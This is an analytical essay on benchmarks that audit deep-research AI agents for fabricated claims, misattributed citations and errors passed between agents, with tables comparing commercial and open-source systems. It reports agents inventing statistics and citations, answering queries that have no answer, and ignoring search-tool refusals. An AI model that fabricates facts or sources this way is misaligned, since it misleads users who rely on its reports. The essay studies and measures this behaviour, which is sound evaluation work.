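Each claim goes through one or two rounds of checking. In the first, a program compares claims in the report with the documents they cite, and all other claims with everything the system retrieved. It cuts the documents into passages of 15 sentences and selects the five most relevant to the claim. If an entailment classifier is more than 99% confident that a passage supports the claim, the claim passes. Otherwise, the program uses DeepSeek-V3.2 to determine whether it passes.

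Only claims that fail the first round go to the second. For a claim with a citation, the program then searches all the retrieved documents for support. The claim is classed as a misattribution if one of them supports it and as a fabrication if none does.

An uncited claim in an intermediate summary gets a different second check, because it may be a comment on the research so far. A judge model compares the claim with earlier claims that passed, and the claim counts as a fabrication if they don't support it. The judge may also accept common knowledge and reasonable next steps.

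The grounding score is the share of claims that end up in either category:

$$
H_G = \frac{|C_{\text{fabrication}}| + |C_{\text{misattribution}}|}{|C_{\text{total}}|}.
$$

A claim passes only if at least one document supports it by itself. The sentence about the footbridge designer's home town needed two passages together, so it would probably fail both rounds and count as a fabrication, even though its citations were correct.

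Zhan and colleagues tested the first round on two collections of claims that people had already checked. The first round gave the right verdict on 94.0% of 659 general claims and 86.2% of 279 scientific ones. The collections contain no wrong citations, so this test doesn't cover the step that separates misattribution from fabrication. The error rates of 6% and 14% are about as large as the fabrication rates the benchmark reports, so small differences between systems mean little.

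### Similar totals, different faults

The table shows three of the six systems.

| Measure | Gemini | OpenAI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims | 10.9% | 14.8% | 10.1% |
| Misattributed claims | 10.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% |
| Noise score (0 is best, 1 is worst) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Deviating actions | 0.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Neglected restrictions | 18.7% | 4.0% | 18.7% |
| Actions built on earlier unsupported claims | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

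Across the six systems, fabrication ranged from roughly 10% to 15% of claims, with Grok highest. Misattribution ranged from 7% to 21%, with Salesforce's system highest.

Four of the systems had similar combined rates of misattribution and fabrication: 21.7% for Gemini, 22.1% for OpenAI, 22.2% for Perplexity and 23.1% for Qwen. OpenAI had fewer misattributions than the other three but more fabrications. An editor could correct a misattribution by citing another page that the system had already found, but would have to do new research to support a fabricated claim or remove it.

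These rates include claims in the system's notes as well as in the report, so a reader of the report alone would encounter different rates. They also aren't comparable with figures that use a different base, such as a share of all errors rather than of claims. According to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, a team at Oppo examined about 1,000 research reports and found that invented content accounted for nearly 20% of the errors. One report gave an investment fund's return as exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, although such data isn't public.

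The choice of queries also raised the rates in DeepHalluBench. Zhan and colleagues ran Gemini on about 330 queries from three existing sets and kept the 25 from each set where it had the worst average across the four scores. They wrote the other 25 queries by altering existing ones. The results therefore describe hard queries rather than ordinary use. The selection may also put Gemini at a disadvantage, because it left out queries that Gemini handled well but another system might have failed.

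The comparison also depends on what each product displays. Grok's web page doesn't show its plans, so Grok has no scores for intent or propagation. If a product reads a page without listing it, a claim from that page looks like a fabrication. The same difficulty arose in AgenticFinBench with agents that provided only partial records.

### Queries without an answer

Half of the 100 queries ask for a short answer, and 25 of those have no correct answer. Zhan and colleagues made these unanswerable queries by changing one detail of a solvable query. One solvable query asks for the first footballer from his birth country to play in the English Premier League, and adds that he spent seven seasons at one club, has two brothers and was born under Taurus. The altered version changes Taurus to Scorpio. A system that ignores the star sign will name the original player.

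The researchers spent about 30 minutes on each altered query to confirm that it had no answer. That search is strong evidence when the query already singles out one person, as here. It is weaker evidence for a query about a musician who quoted a University of Idaho alumnus in an interview, because a musician they didn't consider might fit.

Each system attempted every query twice and got credit if either attempt was right. For the unanswerable queries, the right response was to report that no answer exists. The published rates imply the following counts. The last two columns could be off by a few because the two attempts sometimes differed.

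| System | Unanswerable: declined (of 25) | Answerable: right (of 25) | Answerable: declined | Answerable: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Grok | 2 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Perplexity | 8 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen | 18 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| Salesforce | 20 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

Salesforce's system declined about four-fifths of the queries it should have answered and about four-fifths of those it should have declined, so its refusals don't show that it could tell them apart. It answered no queries correctly but still had the highest overall accuracy, 40%, which is less than the 50% a program would have scored by declining every query.

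Zhan and colleagues describe OpenAI and Perplexity as the only systems that distinguished answerable queries from unanswerable ones. This is doubtful for Perplexity, which seems to have declined more answerable queries than unanswerable ones. Qwen probably gave wrong answers to about half of the answerable queries, although they call it over-conservative.

The answerable queries were very hard, and no system got more than seven right. When a system fails to find an existing answer, it has much the same evidence as when no answer exists. Under Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context, declining to answer would often be right in both cases, but the benchmark counts it as an error when an answer exists.

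Some agents keep answering even when the search tool refuses their query. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tested agents with a retrieval tool that can refuse. One of them, Search-R1, abstained on at most 0.8% of the questions it should have declined, even when the tool correctly refused every one.

### Relevant evidence that the report leaves out

To calculate the noise score, a program groups similar passages from the retrieved documents into clusters and ranks the clusters by relevance to the query. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its passages supported a claim. The penalty for an ignored cluster $c$ is

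$$
P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c},
$$

where $S_c$ is the number of passages in the cluster, $R_c$ is its rank, and $N_c$ is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the system used. The score is the sum of the penalties divided by the sum in an approximate worst case, where the system ignores the most relevant clusters and uses the least relevant.

Suppose there are four clusters of one passage each, and the system uses the first and third. The second cluster has a penalty of 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, because the system ignored it and used one cluster ranked below it. The fourth has no penalty, because nothing ranks below it. In the worst case, the system would have ignored the first and second, for a total of 2/1 + 2/2 = 3. The score is therefore 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

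From these measurements, Zhan and colleagues infer that the systems are biased toward evidence they find early. The systems used far fewer passages in later stages, and the noise score tended to rise even when the best retrieved documents became more relevant. The researchers suggest that a system stops attending to new information once its early findings fill its context.

Research usually narrows as it proceeds, which could produce the same pattern. An early search may supply most of a report's background, while a late one may look for a single missing date. One could separate the two explanations by giving a system the same pages in a different order and checking whether it uses different passages.

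The researchers replaced the model inside Salesforce's system on 20 queries. The early stage accounted for 38.9% of the evidence used with GPT-4o and 39.4% with GPT-5, so they attribute the pattern to how the system organises its work. If the stages are thirds of the trajectory, as elsewhere in the paper, an equal split would be 33%, so this system's preference for early evidence is mild.

They also report a preference for repeated evidence. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, systems ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. But the counting rule favours large clusters, because a cluster counts as used if just one of its passages supports a claim. If a single passage has a 16.4% chance of being used, and passages are independent, a cluster of two would go unused 0.836² ≈ 70% of the time. That would be a gap of about 14 percentage points between one passage and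 two, compared with the reported gap of about 9 between small and large clusters.

Passages in the same cluster resemble one another, so they aren't independent. The rule's true effect is therefore smaller, but it could still explain the whole difference. Naphade's experiment with paraphrased documents is better evidence that repetition matters.

### Early sources of error and rare propagation

Two results on how errors spread seem to conflict. In every system with visible plans, under 2% of planned actions built on an earlier unsupported claim. Yet Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect" in which early errors lead to later ones, and report that over 57% of source errors in Gemini and OpenAI fell in the first third of the trajectory.

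The second result comes from a graph of the errors in each trajectory. The researchers linked two errors if an entailment classifier found that the earlier one entailed the later one, or if a planned action built on an earlier unsupported claim. They then followed the links back to the source errors, where each chain began. They did this only for Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, because the other products don't show enough of their intermediate work.

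The two percentages have different denominators. If an agent plans 200 actions and two of them build on earlier unsupported claims, the propagation rate is 1%. If the graph also contains seven source errors, four of them in the first third, the share of early sources is 57%. Another 100 sound actions in the same period would lower the propagation rate to 0.7% but leave the share of early sources at 57%. The graph also includes links from one claim to another, which the propagation rate leaves out.

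So the 57% shows when the source errors occurred, not how many errors had consequences. It is also less striking than it looks, because a source must come before whatever it leads to. If errors were spread evenly over the trajectory and links joined random pairs of them, the source would be the earlier of the two, and

$$
P(\text{source in first third}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 56\%.
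$$

This is a rough baseline, since real errors are probably not spread evenly. But timing alone could produce a figure close to 57%, even if early errors were not especially harmful. Salesforce's system had fewer early sources, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last third.

The links are also uncertain. Suppose an agent writes at step 3 that electric buses cost twice as much as diesel ones, and at step 9 that they cost more. The first claim entails the second, so the graph would link them if neither had support. But the model may have taken both from its training, in which case removing the first wouldn't prevent the second. The method can also miss real causes. If the false price leads the agent to search for cheap loans and it then misreads a bank's terms, the method wouldn't link the two errors, because the claim about the price doesn't entail the claim about the loan.

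For the short-answer queries, Zhan and colleagues also had a language model identify the earliest error that led to each wrong outcome, which is similar to the decisive error in Who&When. The model most often chose a fabrication in an intermediate summary. The commercial systems also gave false final answers after trajectories in which the audit had found no errors.

Rerunning the agent many times from step 4, with and without the claim from step 3, would show whether that claim caused the one at step 9. Users of the commercial products generally can't restart a search from the middle, but researchers could run this test on Salesforce's system because it is open source.

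## Tracing an unsupported sentence back to the agent that wrote it

Researchers can record exactly what each agent in an open-source system receives and writes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) used such records to trace unsupported sentences in research reports to the agent that introduced the fault. They studied Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench leaderboard in May 2026.

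The three systems divide the work in similar ways. A *searcher* condenses web pages into snippets or summaries, *researchers* turn these into notes with citations, and an *orchestrator* assembles the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters before the orchestrator edits them. A fact may therefore be rewritten three or four times before it reaches the reader, and each rewrite can distort it or lose its citation.

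### Testing an agent against its own inputs

The usual citation check is *global*, because it compares a sentence in the final report with the pages it cites. Hirsch and colleagues add a *local* test, which compares a sentence with the material given to the agent that wrote it. They treat this material as accurate and correctly cited. To pass, the agent must write only what its inputs support, avoid relying on inputs without a citation, and carry the citations over.

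A judge model, GPT-5 mini, first copies every passage in the inputs that supports the sentence. A program confirms that the copies match the inputs word for word. The judge also identifies which citations belong to each passage and to the sentence. The test then goes through four questions in order and stops at the first "no", so each sentence gets at most one label.

| Question | Error if the answer is no | Example from AI-Q's orchestrator |
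|---|---|---|
| Do the inputs fully support the sentence? | Hallucination | A sentence on what Japanese consumers would pay for food safety adds points found in none of the inputs |
| Do the inputs that have citations still support it? | Uncited input reliance | A sentence on interpreting investment models relies on a researcher's note without a citation |
| Does the sentence have a citation? | Uncited output | A note cites Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the sentence based on it cites nothing |
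| Do its citations cover the inputs it needs? | Insufficient citations | A sentence on central banks' reserves cites one World Bank document, but the note with the figures cites another |

For the last question, let $S$ be the set of supporting passages, $C(\sigma)$ the citations of a passage $\sigma$, and $C(s)$ the citations of the sentence. The test keeps only the passages

$$
S_{\text{aligned}} = \{\sigma \in S : C(\sigma) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ C(\sigma) \subseteq C(s)\}
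$$

and checks whether they still entail the sentence. This can be stricter than citation recall. If a note cites pages A and B and the report's sentence cites only A, the test discards the note, and the sentence may fail even though page A supports all of it.

Snippets copied word for word from a page get a simpler test. The judge checks whether the full page supports the snippet, because a quotation can be misleading out of context.

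The local and global tests can disagree in either direction. An orchestrator passes the local test if it accurately repeats a claim that a researcher made up, along with its citation, but the sentence fails the global test. If the orchestrator instead adds a detail from memory, it fails the local test, though the sentence may pass the global one if the cited page happens to contain that detail. This is partly true of the Japanese example, where the cited page discusses some of the added points.

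### From the report back to the search tool

To trace errors, Hirsch and colleagues start with the report sentences that need a citation and fail the global test. They first apply the local test to the agent that wrote the report. If the test finds an error, they attribute it to that agent and stop. Otherwise, they follow the supporting passages to the agents that wrote them and repeat the test until they find an error or reach a web page.

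One of AI-Q's reports covers a new US Space Force office for cislunar space, the region around the Earth and the Moon. The table traces a claim from this report to its origin.

| Agent | What it wrote, in brief | Local test |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | There are plans to integrate tracking data into shared databases | Passes, because the researcher's notes support this and have the same citations |
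| Researcher | The office will put the data into joint databases and distribute it to military and civilian users | Passes, because the search tool's summary supports this |
| Searcher | Officials have confirmed that the data will go into joint databases for both groups | Fails, because none of the retrieved pages contains this |

The summary came from Tavily, the commercial search service that AI-Q uses. The report cites real articles about the office, but none of them contains the claim. A global check would detect that the citations do not support the claim, but it would not show that two of the three agents had represented their inputs correctly.

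Such chains are rare in AI-Q. The published figures imply 236 traced errors, of which 200 began with the orchestrator, 35 with a researcher and only one with the search summaries.

### Mistakes by agent and errors in the report

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 queries from DeepResearch Bench. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. They also sampled up to ten sentences per query from each type of agent, whether or not the sentences had influenced the report. The table's mistake rates come from these samples, and its last column comes from tracing the report's errors.

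| System and agent | Model | Outputs with a mistake | Share of report errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q: orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q: planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | none |
| AI-Q: researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q: search summaries | Tavily | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q: snippets | Tavily | 3.8% | none |
| MS-Agent: orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
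| MS-Agent: reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent: researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | none |
| MS-Agent: page summaries | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | none |
| MS-Agent: snippets | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% | none |
| TrajectoryKit: orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit: researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | none |
| TrajectoryKit: page summaries | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | none |

Agents that condensed one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. AI-Q's search summaries, which combine up to three pages, had a mistake in 62.0% of sampled sentences.

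In AI-Q, 79% of the researcher's mistakes were hallucinations, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. Given their overall mistake rates, the researcher hallucinated in about 56% of its sampled sentences and the orchestrator in about 10%. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator does better because it runs on a stronger model. TrajectoryKit fits this explanation, since it uses one small model throughout and hallucinations are the most common mistake at every stage. But the three systems also differ in their prompts and tools, so a proper test would run the same system with the same model in every role.

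### Why the better agent gets most of the blame

AI-Q's researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final report were traced to the orchestrator. Both can be true because the first figure compares the share of each agent's sentences that contained mistakes, while the second is a share of the errors that reached the reader.

With a citation recall of 58.7%, about 41 of every 100 checked sentences in the report fail. If each failed sentence has one error, then roughly 35 of the errors come from the orchestrator and 6 from earlier agents. An orchestrator error rate of about 35 per 100 sentences is close to the 30.9% mistake rate in the sample.

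The surprising number is the 6. If the other 65 sentences rested on researcher sentences chosen at random, about 46 of them would inherit a mistake. Several things could keep the number so low:

- The orchestrator uses only part of the notes, and it may choose the better-supported parts.
- AI-Q appends the original search snippets to each note, so the orchestrator can use those instead of the researcher's wording.
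- A researcher's local mistake doesn't always make the final sentence fail. A detail that the researcher added from memory may be on the cited page, and the trace then never examines the sentence.
- If the orchestrator also made a mistake, the trace stops there and never reaches the researcher's.

Hirsch and colleagues note that some agent outputs never reach the report, but they don't measure how much each of these factors contributes. Because the 84.7% figure depends on all of them, it doesn't mean that the researcher's work is nearly harmless.

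### Similar report scores, different faults

TrajectoryKit's reports had a citation recall of 7.1% but were competitive with MS-Agent's on RACE, the report-quality score from DeepResearch Bench. This is possible because Du and colleagues score citation support separately from RACE. Hallucinations made up 95% of TrajectoryKit's report errors. Typically, the orchestrator invented a precise statistic and cited a source that doesn't contain it. A judge that grades only the report could count such a statistic as evidence of depth.

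MS-Agent's low recall has a different cause. About 99% of its orchestrator's errors concerned citations. Its agents refer to one another's notes by internal labels such as "Note: 02e74b", and some labels remained in the final report. Hirsch and colleagues discarded them because a reader can't follow them to a source. A program could fix many of these errors by replacing each label with the web addresses stored in the note, whereas TrajectoryKit's invented statistics would need new research or deletion.

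### Two changes to AI-Q

If the diagnosis is right, it should help developers improve the system. Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q, one at a time. In the first, they removed the researchers' notes from the orchestrator's input and left only the snippets from the cited pages. In the second, they added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt: "However, do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

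They tested both on all 50 English queries in DeepResearch Bench. The values after ± are standard errors, which indicate how far each average might be off by chance.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added citation instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

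They conclude that both changes "substantially increase citation recall". The averages did rise by about 5 points, but the standard errors leave room for doubt. If the results for the original system and the snippet version were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$
\sqrt{3.9^2 + 4.1^2} \approx 5.7 .
$$

The 95% range would then be about −6 to +16 points for the improvement and about −5 to +15 points for the added instruction.

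These ranges are probably too wide, because every version answered the same queries. Some queries are hard for all versions, and comparing the versions query by query would remove that shared variation. Even then, a 5-point gain would be distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level only if the versions' results on each query had a correlation of roughly 0.75 to 0.8. The published averages don't show whether the correlation was that high.

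Both changes raised recall, but the two results are not independent because both comparisons use the same run of the original system. If that run happened to score low, both changes would look good. The original system's recall was 58.7% on the first 20 queries and 64.5% on all 50, a larger difference than either change produced. Both changes look promising, but establishing the gain would require several runs per query. The evidence that they did little harm to report quality is stronger. For the snippet version, the RACE scores make a drop of more than about 2 points unlikely.

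After adding the instruction, Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors again and found that the orchestrator's share had fallen from 84.7% to 77.0%. Among the orchestrator's errors, uncited output fell from 48% to 13%, but citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%. The other two kinds of citation error, insufficient citations and reliance on uncited input, must therefore have grown from about 22% to 47% of its errors. The orchestrator apparently started citing sentences that it had previously left uncited, but often without the right sources.

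### How reliable a trace is

To check the local test, annotators labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports using the same categories, plus one for sentences that need no citation. Two annotators judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71). The test matched the final human label for 76% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 63% to 86%.

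The annotators also marked the input sentences that supported each report sentence. The automatic method chose the same input sentences in 75% of the relevant cases. This matters because the trace follows these input sentences to the next agent. Hirsch and colleagues argue that validating the labels and the choice of input sentences validates the whole trace, since the trace uses no other judgements.

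That argument has two gaps. The annotators checked the test only on sentences from AI-Q's final reports, which the orchestrator writes. They did not check it on researchers' notes or search summaries, or on the other two systems, where citations work differently. TrajectoryKit's researchers, for example, don't attach citations to individual sentences, so the method counts every page a researcher found as a source for each of that researcher's sentences.

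Errors can also compound as the trace moves back. If each hop is right 75% of the time and the hops are independent, the chance that two hops are both right is $0.75^2 \approx 56\%$, and the chance for three is about 42%. Real hops are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only illustrative. They may also be too low, since the trace can reach the right agent through a passage that the annotators didn't choose. For most of AI-Q's errors, the trace ended at the orchestrator after a single test, so compounding mainly affects the 15% that were traced further back.

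Blame on the orchestrator can also be wrong, because a single false alarm ends the trace. Suppose 100 report sentences fail, 60 because of the orchestrator and 40 because of a researcher. If the test wrongly faults the orchestrator in a quarter of the 40, the orchestrator gets the blame for 70. If the test instead misses some of the orchestrator's real errors, the orchestrator's share of the blame shrinks. The 76% agreement doesn't show which kind of mistake is more common.

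### Stopping at the first error found

The trace works back from the report, so the first local error it finds is the last one in the chain. People who read failed transcripts usually look instead for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task. Suppose a researcher agent invents the price of an electric bus, and the orchestrator repeats the price but drops the citation. The trace reports one uncited output by the orchestrator. If a developer fixes that, the sentence has a citation but is still unsupported, and only a second trace would show that the researcher invented the price.

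In AI-Q, the researcher's share of errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0% after Hirsch and colleagues added the citation instruction. Some of the rise is automatic, because the shares must add up to 100% and the orchestrator's fell. But some may have come from mistakes in the notes that the orchestrator's citation errors had been hiding.

When the orchestrator drops a citation, the trace could go on to test the researcher as well, because the passages that support the sentence are still in the log. It could not do this for an invented claim, which has no supporting passage to follow. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q were dropped citations.

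*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) takes this broader approach to diagnosing failed tasks. A model examines selected *handoffs*, the points at which one agent uses another's output, and judges whether the receiving agent introduced, passed on or repaired an error. It then reads the whole transcript with these findings and chooses the decisive step, which can be a step with no finding against it. Guo and colleagues stress that a local error may not affect the outcome and that agents may correct it later.

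On 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and its successor, BLADE found the right step at least as often as each of seven other strategies. Its lead over reading the whole transcript at once was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points, depending on the dataset. In the four of five datasets where the researchers tested the handoff findings separately, these findings added 2.4 to 3.4 points. This supports collecting several local findings before assigning blame. However, BLADE looks for the one step that made a task fail, and the researchers did not check whether each sentence of a report was supported.

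A sentence may also go wrong gradually. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming a single decisive error when small ones may accumulate. In an invented example, a web page states that electric buses "may cut fuel costs by up to 40% in mild climates". The researcher writes that they cut fuel costs by up to 40%, and the orchestrator writes that they cut costs by 40%. Under a strict local test, the orchestrator's sentence would fail because it drops "fuel" and "up to", and the trace would stop there. Under a lenient test, both sentences might pass, and the trace would reach the web page without attributing the error to either agent. The prompt that Hirsch and colleagues use could allow this, because it counts a statement as fully supported if the documents support "most information" in it.

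### What the logs must contain

Tracing requires a log of everything each agent received and wrote, along with the text of the pages as the system retrieved them. A transcript of the conversation between agents is not enough. Hirsch and colleagues took the pages from the log instead of downloading them again, which avoids paywalls and later changes to the pages. They also used the log to discard web addresses that the system had never retrieved.

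Tracing sentences to agents took considerable work, even for open-source systems. Hirsch and colleagues wrote a separate program for each system to identify the agents and match their inputs with their outputs. TrajectoryKit already logs every turn, tool call and sub-agent (Lugoloobi, 2026), but the original pages behind its search snippets were unavailable, so the researchers could not test the snippets.

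A log of actions also doesn't show which source supports which claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes recording these links while the agents work. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) argues for making text traceable as it is generated, because ordinary logs often don't show how information moved between agents.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested the effect of attaching such a record to each claim. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and passed each through five small models, which rewrote it in turn. Some models received only the previous text. Others also received the claim's source, evidence, support status and history. The table shows the average share of each output made up of unsupported additions to the original claim.

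| Chain of agents | After one rewrite, text only | After five, text only | After five, with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model five times | 20.7% | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Five different models | 6.0% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The difference is large, but the task was much simpler than writing a report. Each agent had only one claim to pass on, and with the record it had to return that claim in a fixed field. About 96% of the final claims still meant the same as the original, so the models may mostly have copied them. An orchestrator has to select and combine claims from many notes, so it has more chances to alter them. Cao and Dou also didn't test which parts of the record mattered, so the fixed format could account for some of the improvement.

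Even a complete log isn't proof that an agent used a passage, because a passage can support a sentence that the agent wrote without using it, as happens with post-rationalised citations. But if the log includes the orchestrator's inputs, researchers could test this by changing the passage and rerunning only the orchestrator, without repeating the searches.
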